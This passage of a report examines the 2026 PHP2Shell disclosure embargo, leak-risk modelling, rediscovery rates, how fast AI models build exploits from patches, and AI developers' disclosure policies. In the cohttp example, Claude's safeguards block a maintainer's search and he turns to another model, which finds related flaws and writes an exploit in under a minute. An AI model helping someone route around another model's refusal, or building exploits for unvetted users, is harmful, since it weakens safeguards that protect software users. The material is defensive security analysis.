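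Many operators spent the day the embargo ended finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected package and how to tell that it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The ten weeks of preparation had gone into the code and the packages, and could do very little for operators who learned of the flaws when the public did. Organisations could have listed what software they ran, and where, beforehand without knowing about the flaws.

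Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company's network logged thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. By late that day there had been millions. New proof-of-concept exploits appeared within hours of the patch, and attackers tried them on Amazon's honeypots almost immediately.

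Many users had no fix to install, because the PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2. An analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, openly showed a version that was no longer supported, and only 85,000 showed the newest release available before the emergency patches. These counts include servers that an attacker may not have been able to break into. Cisco's research group Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. Changing the embargo could not have helped users of these older versions much, because distributors had no fix to prepare unless they maintained the old versions themselves.

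### What the embargo achieved

The embargo's clearest gain was that fixed versions of four PHP release lines came out together at 14:00 on October 21, when distributors had at least begun building their packages and companies that filter web traffic had prepared defences. The jump in Cloudflare's figures, from thousands of attempts to millions in a day, suggests what would have happened if a finder had simply published the flaw in August.

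The attackers mostly failed. By October 22, the security company Defiant had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes with its Wordfence firewall and had seen no confirmed break-ins on the more than five million WordPress sites it protects. GreyNoise counted 209,276 exploitation attempts from October 21 to October 28. Only two succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable sensors, both from the same address on October 28. These figures don't give a success rate, because not all of the attempts went to vulnerable sensors. SC Media UK's late-October headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, fairly describes the first week.

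Whittaker concludes that the embargo "largely held" and that coordinated disclosure worked, and admits to having expected a wave of mass hacks. Krazit, writing on the evening of the release, thought that a model process had broken down "at the moment of truth". They are judging different things. A growing group kept the details from the public for ten weeks, and the last-minute failures took away a day of preparation and left some hours of exposure. But Whittaker also says that everyone got lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Nobody can tell how much of the quiet first week was due to the embargo and how much to the difficulty of the attack. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the overnight wait on October 20 could have gone very badly.

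The embargo also failed to keep the flaws from every attacker, as the attempt of October 17 shows. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may well have been true in August, but somebody else could have found them by October. During those last days, defenders outside the group had no reason to look for an intrusion. Amazon has since advised them to investigate activity dating back to at least October 17. It also argues that organisations should measure patching time in hours, because the usual targets of seven or 30 days for critical flaws on internet-facing systems assume that attackers take longer than they now do.

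Break-ins followed, and CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on October 26. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers with links to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. Firewalls are often sealed appliances whose owners have to wait for the manufacturer's update, as the owners of Libsatchel's routers would.

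### How the PHP Foundation changed its process

The Foundation's reforms mainly address the stalled fix. The PHP security team has begun changing its rules to allow majority decisions and encourage compromise. A single member who objects to every option should no longer be able to delay a fix for months. The Foundation also says that a serious flaw would now reach its leadership much sooner if hard trade-offs were delaying the fix.

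Much of the reorganisation was already under way when the August reports arrived. In May 2026 the Foundation created an Ecosystem Security Team to work alongside the existing security team, sorting reports, coordinating repairs and strengthening the code. Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI Security Engineer in Residence, improved communication between the Foundation and the existing team. Alexandre Daubois joined in July to handle reports and fix the flaws, and Daniel Scherzer joined in September to work on hardening. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it has since added OpenAI's Daybreak Red to help check whether reports and exploits are real. A person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

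These people and tools probably explain how the team finished a repair in ten weeks after failing for two years. The Foundation says that without its funding it could not have put several people on the problem full time. It now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for more of this work, because reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. The staffing changes would not have stopped a forum post or a video, because those depended on people outside the Foundation. Part of the response has also come from outside the Foundation. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage disclosure plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP case. Under that plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

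### More critical flaws in November

On November 19 PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server, one of which was due to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell in the October patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Secrecy may have contributed, because an embargo limits who can review a fix. But the Log4j maintainers wrote their first fix in public and it was incomplete too. Several attempts since 2024 had failed to fix the PHP memory problem, and a difficult repair can go wrong whether or not it is done in secret.

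Another flaw had been public for much longer than the PHP2Shell rumour. CVE-2026-115560, which also allows attackers to run code, became public on October 23, two days after the emergency release. On the morning of November 19, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP was still preparing the update for it. For nearly four weeks, attackers and defenders could read about the flaw, but there was no official fix to install.

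## How long can a secret shared by many parties hold?

The PHP embargo held for ten weeks, with close to 100 vendors involved by the end. A rough estimate of how quickly shared secrets leak helps in judging whether that was normal or lucky.

### An illustrative model

An embargo can fail because a hostile outsider finds the flaw independently, or because somebody in the embargo group lets it out. Suppose that both risks stay the same from week to week and that the parties act independently. The chance that the secret lasts T weeks is then

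exp(−(r + n·m)·T)

Here r is the weekly rate of hostile rediscovery, n is the number of members, m is the weekly leak rate per member, and exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. The model and the numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of the odds for any real embargo.

With n = 100, m = 0.0005 and r = 0.02, the members together contribute 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05 a week, more than twice the outsiders' 0.02, for a total of 0.07. The secret then has about a 50% chance of surviving ten weeks (exponent −0.7) and about an 87% chance of surviving two weeks (exponent −0.14). The members in this example aren't especially careless, since each would leak about once in 38 years of continuous embargoes.

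The risk of a leak depends on the number of members multiplied by the weeks each one holds the secret, so adding members later lowers it. If ten companies work on the fix for eight weeks and the other 90 join for the last two, the group accumulates 280 member-weeks, instead of 1,000 if all 100 joined at the start, and the chance of keeping the secret for ten weeks rises from 50% to 71%. PHP's organisers did something similar when they told the Linux distributions only days before the release.

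Each new member slightly lowers the chance that the secret holds. In the ten-week example, a 101st member takes it from 49.7% to 49.4%. But that member can also have a fix ready on release day, which leaves fewer users unprepared. Suppose, pessimistically, that a leak leaves every user unprepared. Adding a member then protects more people on average if it increases the number of covered users by more than about m·T, which is 0.5% for ten weeks and 0.1% for two. If Libsatchel's router manufacturer would add 0.3%, the maintainers should tell it two weeks before release but not ten. This calculation counts a hospital's router the same as a home router and ignores that a leak does less harm once the fix is finished.

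### Where the model goes wrong

Some members are more likely to leak than others. A group of 99 careful members with a leak rate of 0.0002 each and one careless member with a rate of 0.03 has the same total risk as the group above. Leaving out the careless member would raise the chance that the secret holds for ten weeks from 50% to 67%, but leaving out any other member would hardly change it. Organisers seldom know in advance which member is the careless one. In the PHP case, one of the finders published a video by mistake.

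Nobody seems to have measured m, but Openwall's figures for its private lists give a sense of scale. The lists handled 139 reports in 2026, at 8.62 days each and with about 20 members, which comes to roughly 3,400 member-weeks. At m = 0.0005, members would have leaked one or two of those reports. This shows how small the assumed rate is, but it isn't evidence that the rate is right.

Risk also rises as the release approaches, because more people are building packages, writing advisories and arranging staff for release day. The model assigns less than 3% of the total risk to the last two days of a ten-week embargo, but in the PHP case nearly all the visible failures came in those two days. If that pattern is common, cutting quiet weeks from the start of an embargo helps less than the model predicts, and keeping the final stage short and orderly helps more.

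Finally, the model leaves out the clues that accumulate before a secret breaks. People worked out Meltdown from a strange patch, missing comments and one engineer's email. Each clue raises r for everyone who sees it. Members produce many of these clues while they prepare, so r also depends on n, although the formula treats the two as independent.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

The older estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered come from a debate about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), through which the US government decides whether to keep a flaw for its own use or report it to the vendor. Keeping a flaw puts few people at risk if nobody else is likely to find it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often separate parties reported the same flaw in Chrome, Android, Firefox or OpenSSL. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one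 duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

Within a month of the first report, 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws had a second finder. The weekly rates are about 0.017 and 0.035, on either side of the 0.02 in the example. They are only a rough guide to r, because most people who report a flaw to the vendor are not hostile, and people who find one and keep quiet are never counted. More than 60% of the rediscoveries came in the first month, which suggests that risk falls with time. Part of that drop may reflect vendors releasing patches, since there is little reason to report a flaw that has been fixed. Some duplicates are also missing because of poor records. Herr and colleagues found only two among 57 OpenSSL flaws, and the project's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, though two teams had found it.

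RAND, an American research institute, estimated a much lower rediscovery rate the same year from a private collection of exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance of someone else independently discovering one of these flaws was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% in the first 90 days. The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. The yearly figure is equivalent to about 0.1% a week, roughly 15 to 30 times lower than the rates for Chrome and Android. The dataset was small, and a group that builds exploits for its own use may well hold flaws that are harder to find than the ones people report to Google.

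Maintainers who receive AI-assisted reports now describe much more duplication. In the discussion that Stanley started on the oss-security list, Douglas Bagnall wrote in May 2026 that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had already told the list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues while an embargo was still running. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) draws on experience with the data-transfer tool curl and attributes the duplicates to several people running the same tools.

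More people are also looking for flaws. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, found in *SoK* that CVE records credited 10,326 distinct finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. These figures include only people who chose to report. Anand, in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, describes ten people finding the same critical bug within six weeks. The Decoder relays the question of how many others find a flaw and stay quiet if ten honest researchers find it. The value of r depends on that number, which nobody knows.

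Converting Samba's one-third rediscovery share into a weekly rate requires knowing how long a typical bug stays private, which Bagnall doesn't say. The rate is about 0.04 if bugs stay private for ten weeks and about 0.10 if they stay private for four. The table shows the model's results at these rates, with the same 100 members and leak rate and with every rediscovery treated as hostile.

| Basis for the rediscovery rate | Weekly rate r | Secret lasts ten weeks | Secret lasts two weeks |
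|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection, 2017 | 0.001 | 60% | 90% |
| Chrome, Herr and colleagues | 0.017 | 51% | 87% |
| Android, Herr and colleagues | 0.035 | 43% | 84% |
| Samba, 2026, if bugs stay private for ten weeks | 0.04 | 41% | 84% |
| Samba, 2026, if bugs stay private for four weeks | 0.10 | 22% | 74% |

Treating every rediscovery as hostile overstates the danger, because an honest second finder usually joins the embargo group, which adds one to n. Leaving out silent finders understates the danger, and it isn't clear which error is larger. Even so, the two-week column ranges only from 74% to 90% across a hundredfold difference in rates, while the ten-week column ranges from 22% to 60%. Organisers who don't know r can still plan a two-week embargo with some confidence, provided the fix is nearly ready when the embargo starts.

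Tests of AI models suggest that rediscovery is less common than Samba's experience implies. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo had three models search the same code in three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 distinct issues remained. All three models had found only one of them, and 100 came from a single model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether models could find six flaws already linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos when told which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, though newer models would probably do better.

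These results can be reconciled with Samba's, because Echo compared three models, whereas a popular project receives reports from many people, some of whom run the same model repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that repeated scans by models below the frontier rediscovered more of the flaws that AI had already found. Spreading the same number of scans across different models rediscovered more still, because the models' blind spots only partly overlap. The rediscovery rate therefore depends heavily on how many people are searching a piece of code. A flaw in an obscure library may stay private for months, while one in PHP or the Linux kernel will probably be rediscovered much sooner.

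### What a clue is worth

Outsiders who get a clue about a flaw know where to search for it. The best-documented recent example involves cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs written in the language OCaml. In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street privately sent cohttp's maintainers a report of a flaw, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable, that could let a visitor reach files outside the folder a web server is meant to share. The maintainer Anil Madhavapeddy describes what happened next in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026).

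Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for similar problems in the affected code. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, but another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, independently found several related issues. The agent then built a working exploit against a test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly so that more people could review it, a process that normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes that matched the flaw.

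The probes are the weaker evidence. Scanners send web servers this sort of request all the time, so a burst in one site's logs could be a coincidence. Even if it was not, the probes came after the fix was public, not while only the reporter and maintainers knew. The agent's search is more worrying for embargoes because it needed only a rough description. But Madhavapeddy knew which part of which library to search and what kind of mistake to look for, which is much more than most rumours contain. Chainguard's search of PHP started from less and still succeeded, though Chainguard is a specialist company and used a frontier model.

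In a 2024 experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 a set of 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when it had the CVE descriptions and 7% when it did not. Current models are far stronger, so the 7% would be higher today, but the gap shows how much the agent depended on being told what to look for. This is a reason to keep descriptions out of calendar invitations, ticket titles and draft announcements.

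Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, publicised the cohttp case and quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who said the speed "appears incompatible with existing open source embargo practices". Schneier was also one of the three who estimated rediscovery in 2017, when people usually worried that a second person would stumble on the same flaw without any hint. Whether projects should give up embargoes as a result depends on the flaw.

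Many projects publish the fix, a strong clue to the flaw, before they announce the flaw itself. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs whose patches were available on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the developers had committed the fix before the CVE record was published, with a median gap of 18 days and a mean of 147. Not all of these gaps are lapses in secrecy, since some projects announce a flaw themselves before the CVE record appears. Still, anyone who watches the code often has a couple of weeks' lead over people who wait for the CVE record.

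### From patch to attack

The damage from a leaked patch depends on how long attackers need to turn it into an exploit. When that took weeks, a fix that became public a few days early did little harm. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

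Anthropic has measured how far AI shortens that time. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several of the company's models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. (An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some systems have not yet patched.) Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, produced an input that triggered the flaw for 14 of the patches, the first in about 12 minutes. It then built eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 built two. For these patches, the median time between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and reaching users in a release was 19 days.

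Withholding the source code gave only limited protection. Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 patches for the Windows kernel, for which the models had only compiled programs, Microsoft's short advisories and other public information. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. All eight exploits would have been ready before Microsoft's managed update service, Autopatch, delivered the patch to any of a company's computers.

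Anthropic was testing its models with their safeguards off, and the Firefox tests ran only on the JavaScript component, without the rest of the browser's defences. But restricting the model does not keep others from gaining the same ability for long. According to Lbath and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could develop attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each was released. Individuals also report building exploits quickly. The Decoder reports that Anand built one in 30 minutes with a language model's help after the web framework React received several security patches.

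In *CyberBinGym*, university researchers Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that agents were good at locating flaws from compiled patches but much less reliable at exploiting them. They gave agents the old and patched versions of programs from 53 open-source projects, with no source code and no description. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, identified and triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and exploited it in 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 triggered 64 and exploited none. On a subset of 20 tasks, giving Codex the patched program as well as the vulnerable one raised its exploit rate from 10% to 25%. When the researchers turned on the protections that compilers normally add, Codex could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited without them.

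A patch quickly reveals where the flaw is, and often how to trigger it, but a dependable attack is still harder to build against well-protected programs. This difference matters most to the downstream users who wait longest for a fix, because the delay gives attackers time for several attempts. Linux kernel fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions that distributions and phone makers maintain, and some are overlooked for more than half a year, according to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026).

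Public records do not yet show attacks speeding up to match. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE records. The median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days in earlier years.

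Claims that attack times have collapsed usually rest on Mandiant's series. Lbath and colleagues report that its average gap between a patch and the first known attack was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, five in 2023 and an estimated −7 in 2025, so on average the attack came before the patch. Most of that fall happened before AI agents could find flaws in real software. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) makes the same point about a different dataset, the Zero Day Clock, and warns that it is skewed towards fast cases because it includes only flaws with known exploits. In that data, the share of all CVEs that attackers exploit has dropped from about 1.5% to under 1%.

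Lbath and colleagues suggest that the figures may be flat because defenders are handling more findings without falling behind, or because attackers are not yet using these tools widely or in ways the lists would capture. An embargo group has more reason to plan for the second possibility, because attackers can adopt the tools faster than a hundred vendors can change their release schedules. The CISA figures cover only CVE records published up to mid-July 2026, so they do not include PHP2Shell, where the first recorded attempt came four days before the patch.

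## What do AI developers do with the flaws their models find?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use their models to look for flaws in software that other people maintain, and a developer that finds a flaw this way can set the deadline for everyone who has to fix it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) contain the two companies' current rules. Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero. Willis announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep would join Project Zero's trial of Reporting Transparency, which adds an early public notice to the 90+30 deadlines. OpenSSF publishes a template disclosure policy that any researcher can copy word for word.

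| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero and Big Sleep | OpenSSF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a finding before reporting it | Usually a human researcher | A security engineer | No review step in the published rules | Left to the reporter |
| Default deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others; 90 for reports sent before 2027 | None | 90 days | 90 days |
| What shortens it | Attacks: 7 days | Attacks, silence or a slow repair can lead to publication | Attacks: 7 days; a refusal to fix | Attacks: 7 days; 35 days without engagement; a refusal to fix |
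| What extends it | 14 days on request if a fix is progressing; more for very hard repairs | No deadline to extend | 14 days if a fix is due; 3 days for flaws under attack | 14 days if a fix is scheduled; extreme circumstances |
| Patch offered | Where possible, with its origin labelled | Not in the policy, but yes in Patch the Planet | Often | Encouraged where possible |
| Several parties affected | Aims to notify them all before publishing | May tell coordinators and agencies such as CISA without the vendor's consent | Does not share reports with third parties by default | Date can move for a new class of flaw, such as Spectre |
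| Published meanwhile | A hash, then severity ratings | Nothing by default | Vendor, product and dates | Nothing |

### Deadlines, and whether developers keep them

Anthropic is dropping the 90-day deadline. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. The company now sees the same flaws rediscovered more often as models improve, and notes that models can also help write the fixes. From January 1, 2027, it will take an unanswered report to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30, and will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45.

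The PHP case supports the argument about rediscovery, but it also shows that repairs can take longer than the new rule allows. A report sent on August 11 would have had a deadline of September 10, or September 24 with the extension. PHP's paid staff needed until October 21, even with help from frontier models. Anthropic can move a deadline for exceptionally complex repairs and probably would have done so here. For the hardest flaws in shared code, that exception may matter more than the 30-day deadline.

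Maintainers can influence the deadline too. Anthropic generally accepts a maintainer's severity rating unless it has credible evidence of attacks, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high usually gets 15 more days.

So far Anthropic has not always published on time. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline. In November Anthropic said that it still held overdue reports of high and critical flaws, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. Google Project Zero has been much stricter. It lists only ten extensions in 2,103 cases, including those for Spectre and Meltdown and for four flaws in Exynos phone modems. That strictness gives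 vendors some reason to take its deadline seriously, and Anthropic will need a similar record before maintainers plan around its 30 days.

VulnCheck also thought that Anthropic's earlier policy contradicted itself about when details become public, and the new text still has the problem. Anthropic aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch is released, whichever comes first, but also to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. These aims are consistent if the first "details" means a short advisory, but a distributor planning its release would want Anthropic to say so.

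OpenAI sets no disclosure deadline. It introduced its policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), saying it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, which is close to the vendor-controlled approach that Project Zero abandoned because fixes took too long. OpenAI can publish without consent if the maintainer is unreachable or has not acted diligently, if attacks have begun, or if it judges that publishing is essential to protect people or property, including its own. It also reserves the right to deviate from the policy. A maintainer with a difficult repair gets more time from OpenAI than from Anthropic, but cannot know in advance how much.

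The companies also differ on whether to warn their own teams early. When OpenAI finds a flaw in outside software, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses that software and, if so, alerts the appropriate teams. Project Zero gives Google's services no such head start, reasoning that Google should face the same conditions as everyone else. OpenAI's approach is understandable for a company that attackers target, but it lets OpenAI protect itself before other users hear about the flaw.

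### Findings that no person has checked

A false report wastes a volunteer's evening, so checking a flaw before reporting it matters almost as much as the deadline. OpenAI has a security engineer review anything an automated system finds. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews it.

Anthropic reports the flaws its models find by two routes. Six outside security firms reproduce some findings, judge their severity and write the reports for maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings directly to maintainers without that independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Anthropic (2026) warns that these direct reports, which made up almost two-thirds of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November 2, may contain false positives. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance in its disclosure policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each report, unless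 its own staff check most of the direct ones.

Anthropic's new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed. These include results from OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans critical open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. Vendors that use these projects did not sign up, and they have no disclosure date to prepare for.

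OpenSSF has no finished rules for automated findings either. Its model policy, version 0.1.1, covers manual reports, which a person writes. It gives maintainers 21 days to respond, and if they haven't committed to a fix after 35 days, the finder may publish everything. OpenSSF accepts that reporting by hand to every maintainer may be unreasonable for common flaws that software can both detect and repair. One of its working groups is drafting rules for sending automated reports with fixes attached.

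### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin heads. Quartz (2026) puts the total at about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security through the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation. Zemlin expected maintainers to get the tools free, and reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer who had been sceptical, now thought some AI-written patches "pretty good".

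At first, participants had to keep what they found confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. This was a contractual obligation, unlike the informal embargoes that CERT/CC describes. Anthropic said the participants had asked for the agreements, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. That is plausible, since a bank would not want other participants discussing flaws in its systems. But the same clause could stop the bank from warning others about a flaw in a software library they all used.

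In May, US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic loosened its rule the same week, and Project Glasswing partners may now share findings outside the programme if they follow responsible disclosure practices. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the permitted recipients as security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers and the press. Financial regulators had been privately pressing for such a change.

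Under the change, each partner follows its own disclosure policy, like any other finder. Anthropic's deadlines apply only to flaws that Anthropic discovers, so a partner using the same model on the same code can follow a different timetable. Google, for example, has a company-wide deadline of 90 days. From January, a critical flaw that Mythos finds could become public after 30 days or after 90, depending on which company was using the model.

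### How the ledger commits to a secret

Anthropic keeps a public ledger showing that it has recorded a flaw without showing what the flaw is. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company writes a structured document for each finding, containing the project, the location in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept. It then runs the document through SHA-3-512, a standard hash function that turns a document of any length into a 512-bit string. Changing one character of the document gives an unrelated string, and there is no known practical way to recover the document from the string.

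Anthropic publishes a document's hash first and the document much later. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the published hash, which shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding in the meantime. If the Libsatchel flaw were in the ledger, an attacker who suspected the library could not use the hash to confirm the guess without reproducing Anthropic's description word for word.

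Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the entry shows outsiders only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends the report, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, warned readers of the oss-security list that *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* counts a flaw as "disclosed" once Anthropic has told the maintainers, even if it has not told the public (Coopersmith, 2026).

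The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the date on each entry from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Outsiders can prove when an entry existed only if they saved a copy of the page. The ledger is still a useful check on Anthropic, because hashes stay on it even when a finding is withdrawn, and outsiders can count overdue reports.

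The ledger does not help the people downstream, who cannot tell whether their software is affected. By contrast, Google's public list names the vendor or project and the product within about a week of a report, along with the reporting date and the deadline, but it commits to no details. If Libsatchel's router manufacturer watched the list, it would learn that a fix was coming. Willis argues that such a notice does not help attackers. Google Project Zero likewise judged that announcing a flaw in, say, Android's media server would not materially help an attacker.

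That was a fair judgement when searching a large component took an expert weeks, but Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night after hearing only that something was coming. Google Project Zero's list has some entries as narrow as "Image Frameworks" at Apple, although Apple's closed code is harder to search than a small open library. Libsatchel's name alone would direct an attacker to a few thousand lines of code. The risk would fall if every developer listed all its AI findings, because popular projects would then be on the list nearly all the time, but distributors would also learn little from the list.

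### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, focuses on repairing flaws. It pairs OpenAI's strongest security models with human engineers, at first from the security company Trail of Bits, who review the findings and help to write the patches. The programme began on June 22, 2026 as part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider effort to find and fix flaws with AI. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes using its models to find and patch critical flaws in major browsers, network infrastructure, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel.

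Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the first week produced hundreds of bugs across 19 projects. The engineers submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and filed 51 issues, while many more findings were still in private disclosure. These figures come from a partner describing its own work. They show that the team separated findings it could handle at once from those that needed an embargo, but not how many of the changes the maintainers accepted. Calif's later report on PHP needed a much larger embargo.

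### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI published its plan for critical flaws on October 21, the day PHP released the fix. It is meant for flaws that reach many products at once, and Zorz sets out the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also point frontier models at the fix to look for ways around it and for related flaws.
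2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, a hosting provider might test a temporary defence, and a security company might write rules that block the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, they contacted CISA, the National Cyber Director's office, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and partners in other countries.
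4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan have settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators to install it.

Bringing most members in at the fourth stage gives each of them fewer weeks in which to leak. Searching for ways around the fix is the most useful addition to older practice, because it partly replaces the public review that an embargo rules out. It does not guarantee a complete fix. For example, one of PHP's November patches had to complete a repair made in October.

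The place of governments in this order is more debatable. They are told before the wider group of distributors, although a distributor can build a package and most agencies cannot. Manion's testimony on Meltdown gives one reason, that agencies need time to prepare accurate advice for infrastructure operators. But telling several agencies adds several places from which the secret could leak, just before the wider group is told anyway.

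OpenAI proposes three criteria for early access: an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and each should receive only the information its job requires. One might receive logs showing signs of an attack, and another a working exploit. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", so sharing only a small amount of information is still risky.

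Published criteria would have helped the small cloud providers in 2018, which had no way to argue that they resembled Amazon. But OpenAI does not weight its criteria, so they do not settle hard cases. For example, Libsatchel's router manufacturer needs a long time to act, which is a reason to tell it early, but if it has no security team, it fails the criterion on sensitive information.

The maintainers make the final decision about who hears first. That is sensible, because they own the code and see all the requests, and because it keeps a company with a commercial interest from making that choice. But three volunteers may then have to judge whether a foreign hosting firm can keep a secret while they are writing the fix.

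The group would reconsider the date if attackers exploit the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch reveals it, or if a stalled repair increases the risk to users. Each of these triggers calls for a discussion but does not by itself require release. Discussion was the problem in the PHP case, where Lorenc and Adermann disagreed about whether attempted attacks counted as exploitation. The plan does not settle that question or specify what a member may do if it loses the argument.

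OpenAI left several questions open and asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long an embargo should last, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to patch systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. For example, a city that has lost the passwords to its routers could use a flaw to get in and repair them. This may be reasonable with proof of ownership, though a failed repair could disable a device that somebody depends on.

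OpenAI's longer-term idea goes further. A scanner would permanently search the whole internet for vulnerable systems and either warn their owners or patch the systems itself. Patching would change strangers' computers without permission unless the owners had agreed beforehand, and attackers would have a strong reason to steal the scanner.

### When several models find the same flaw in one week

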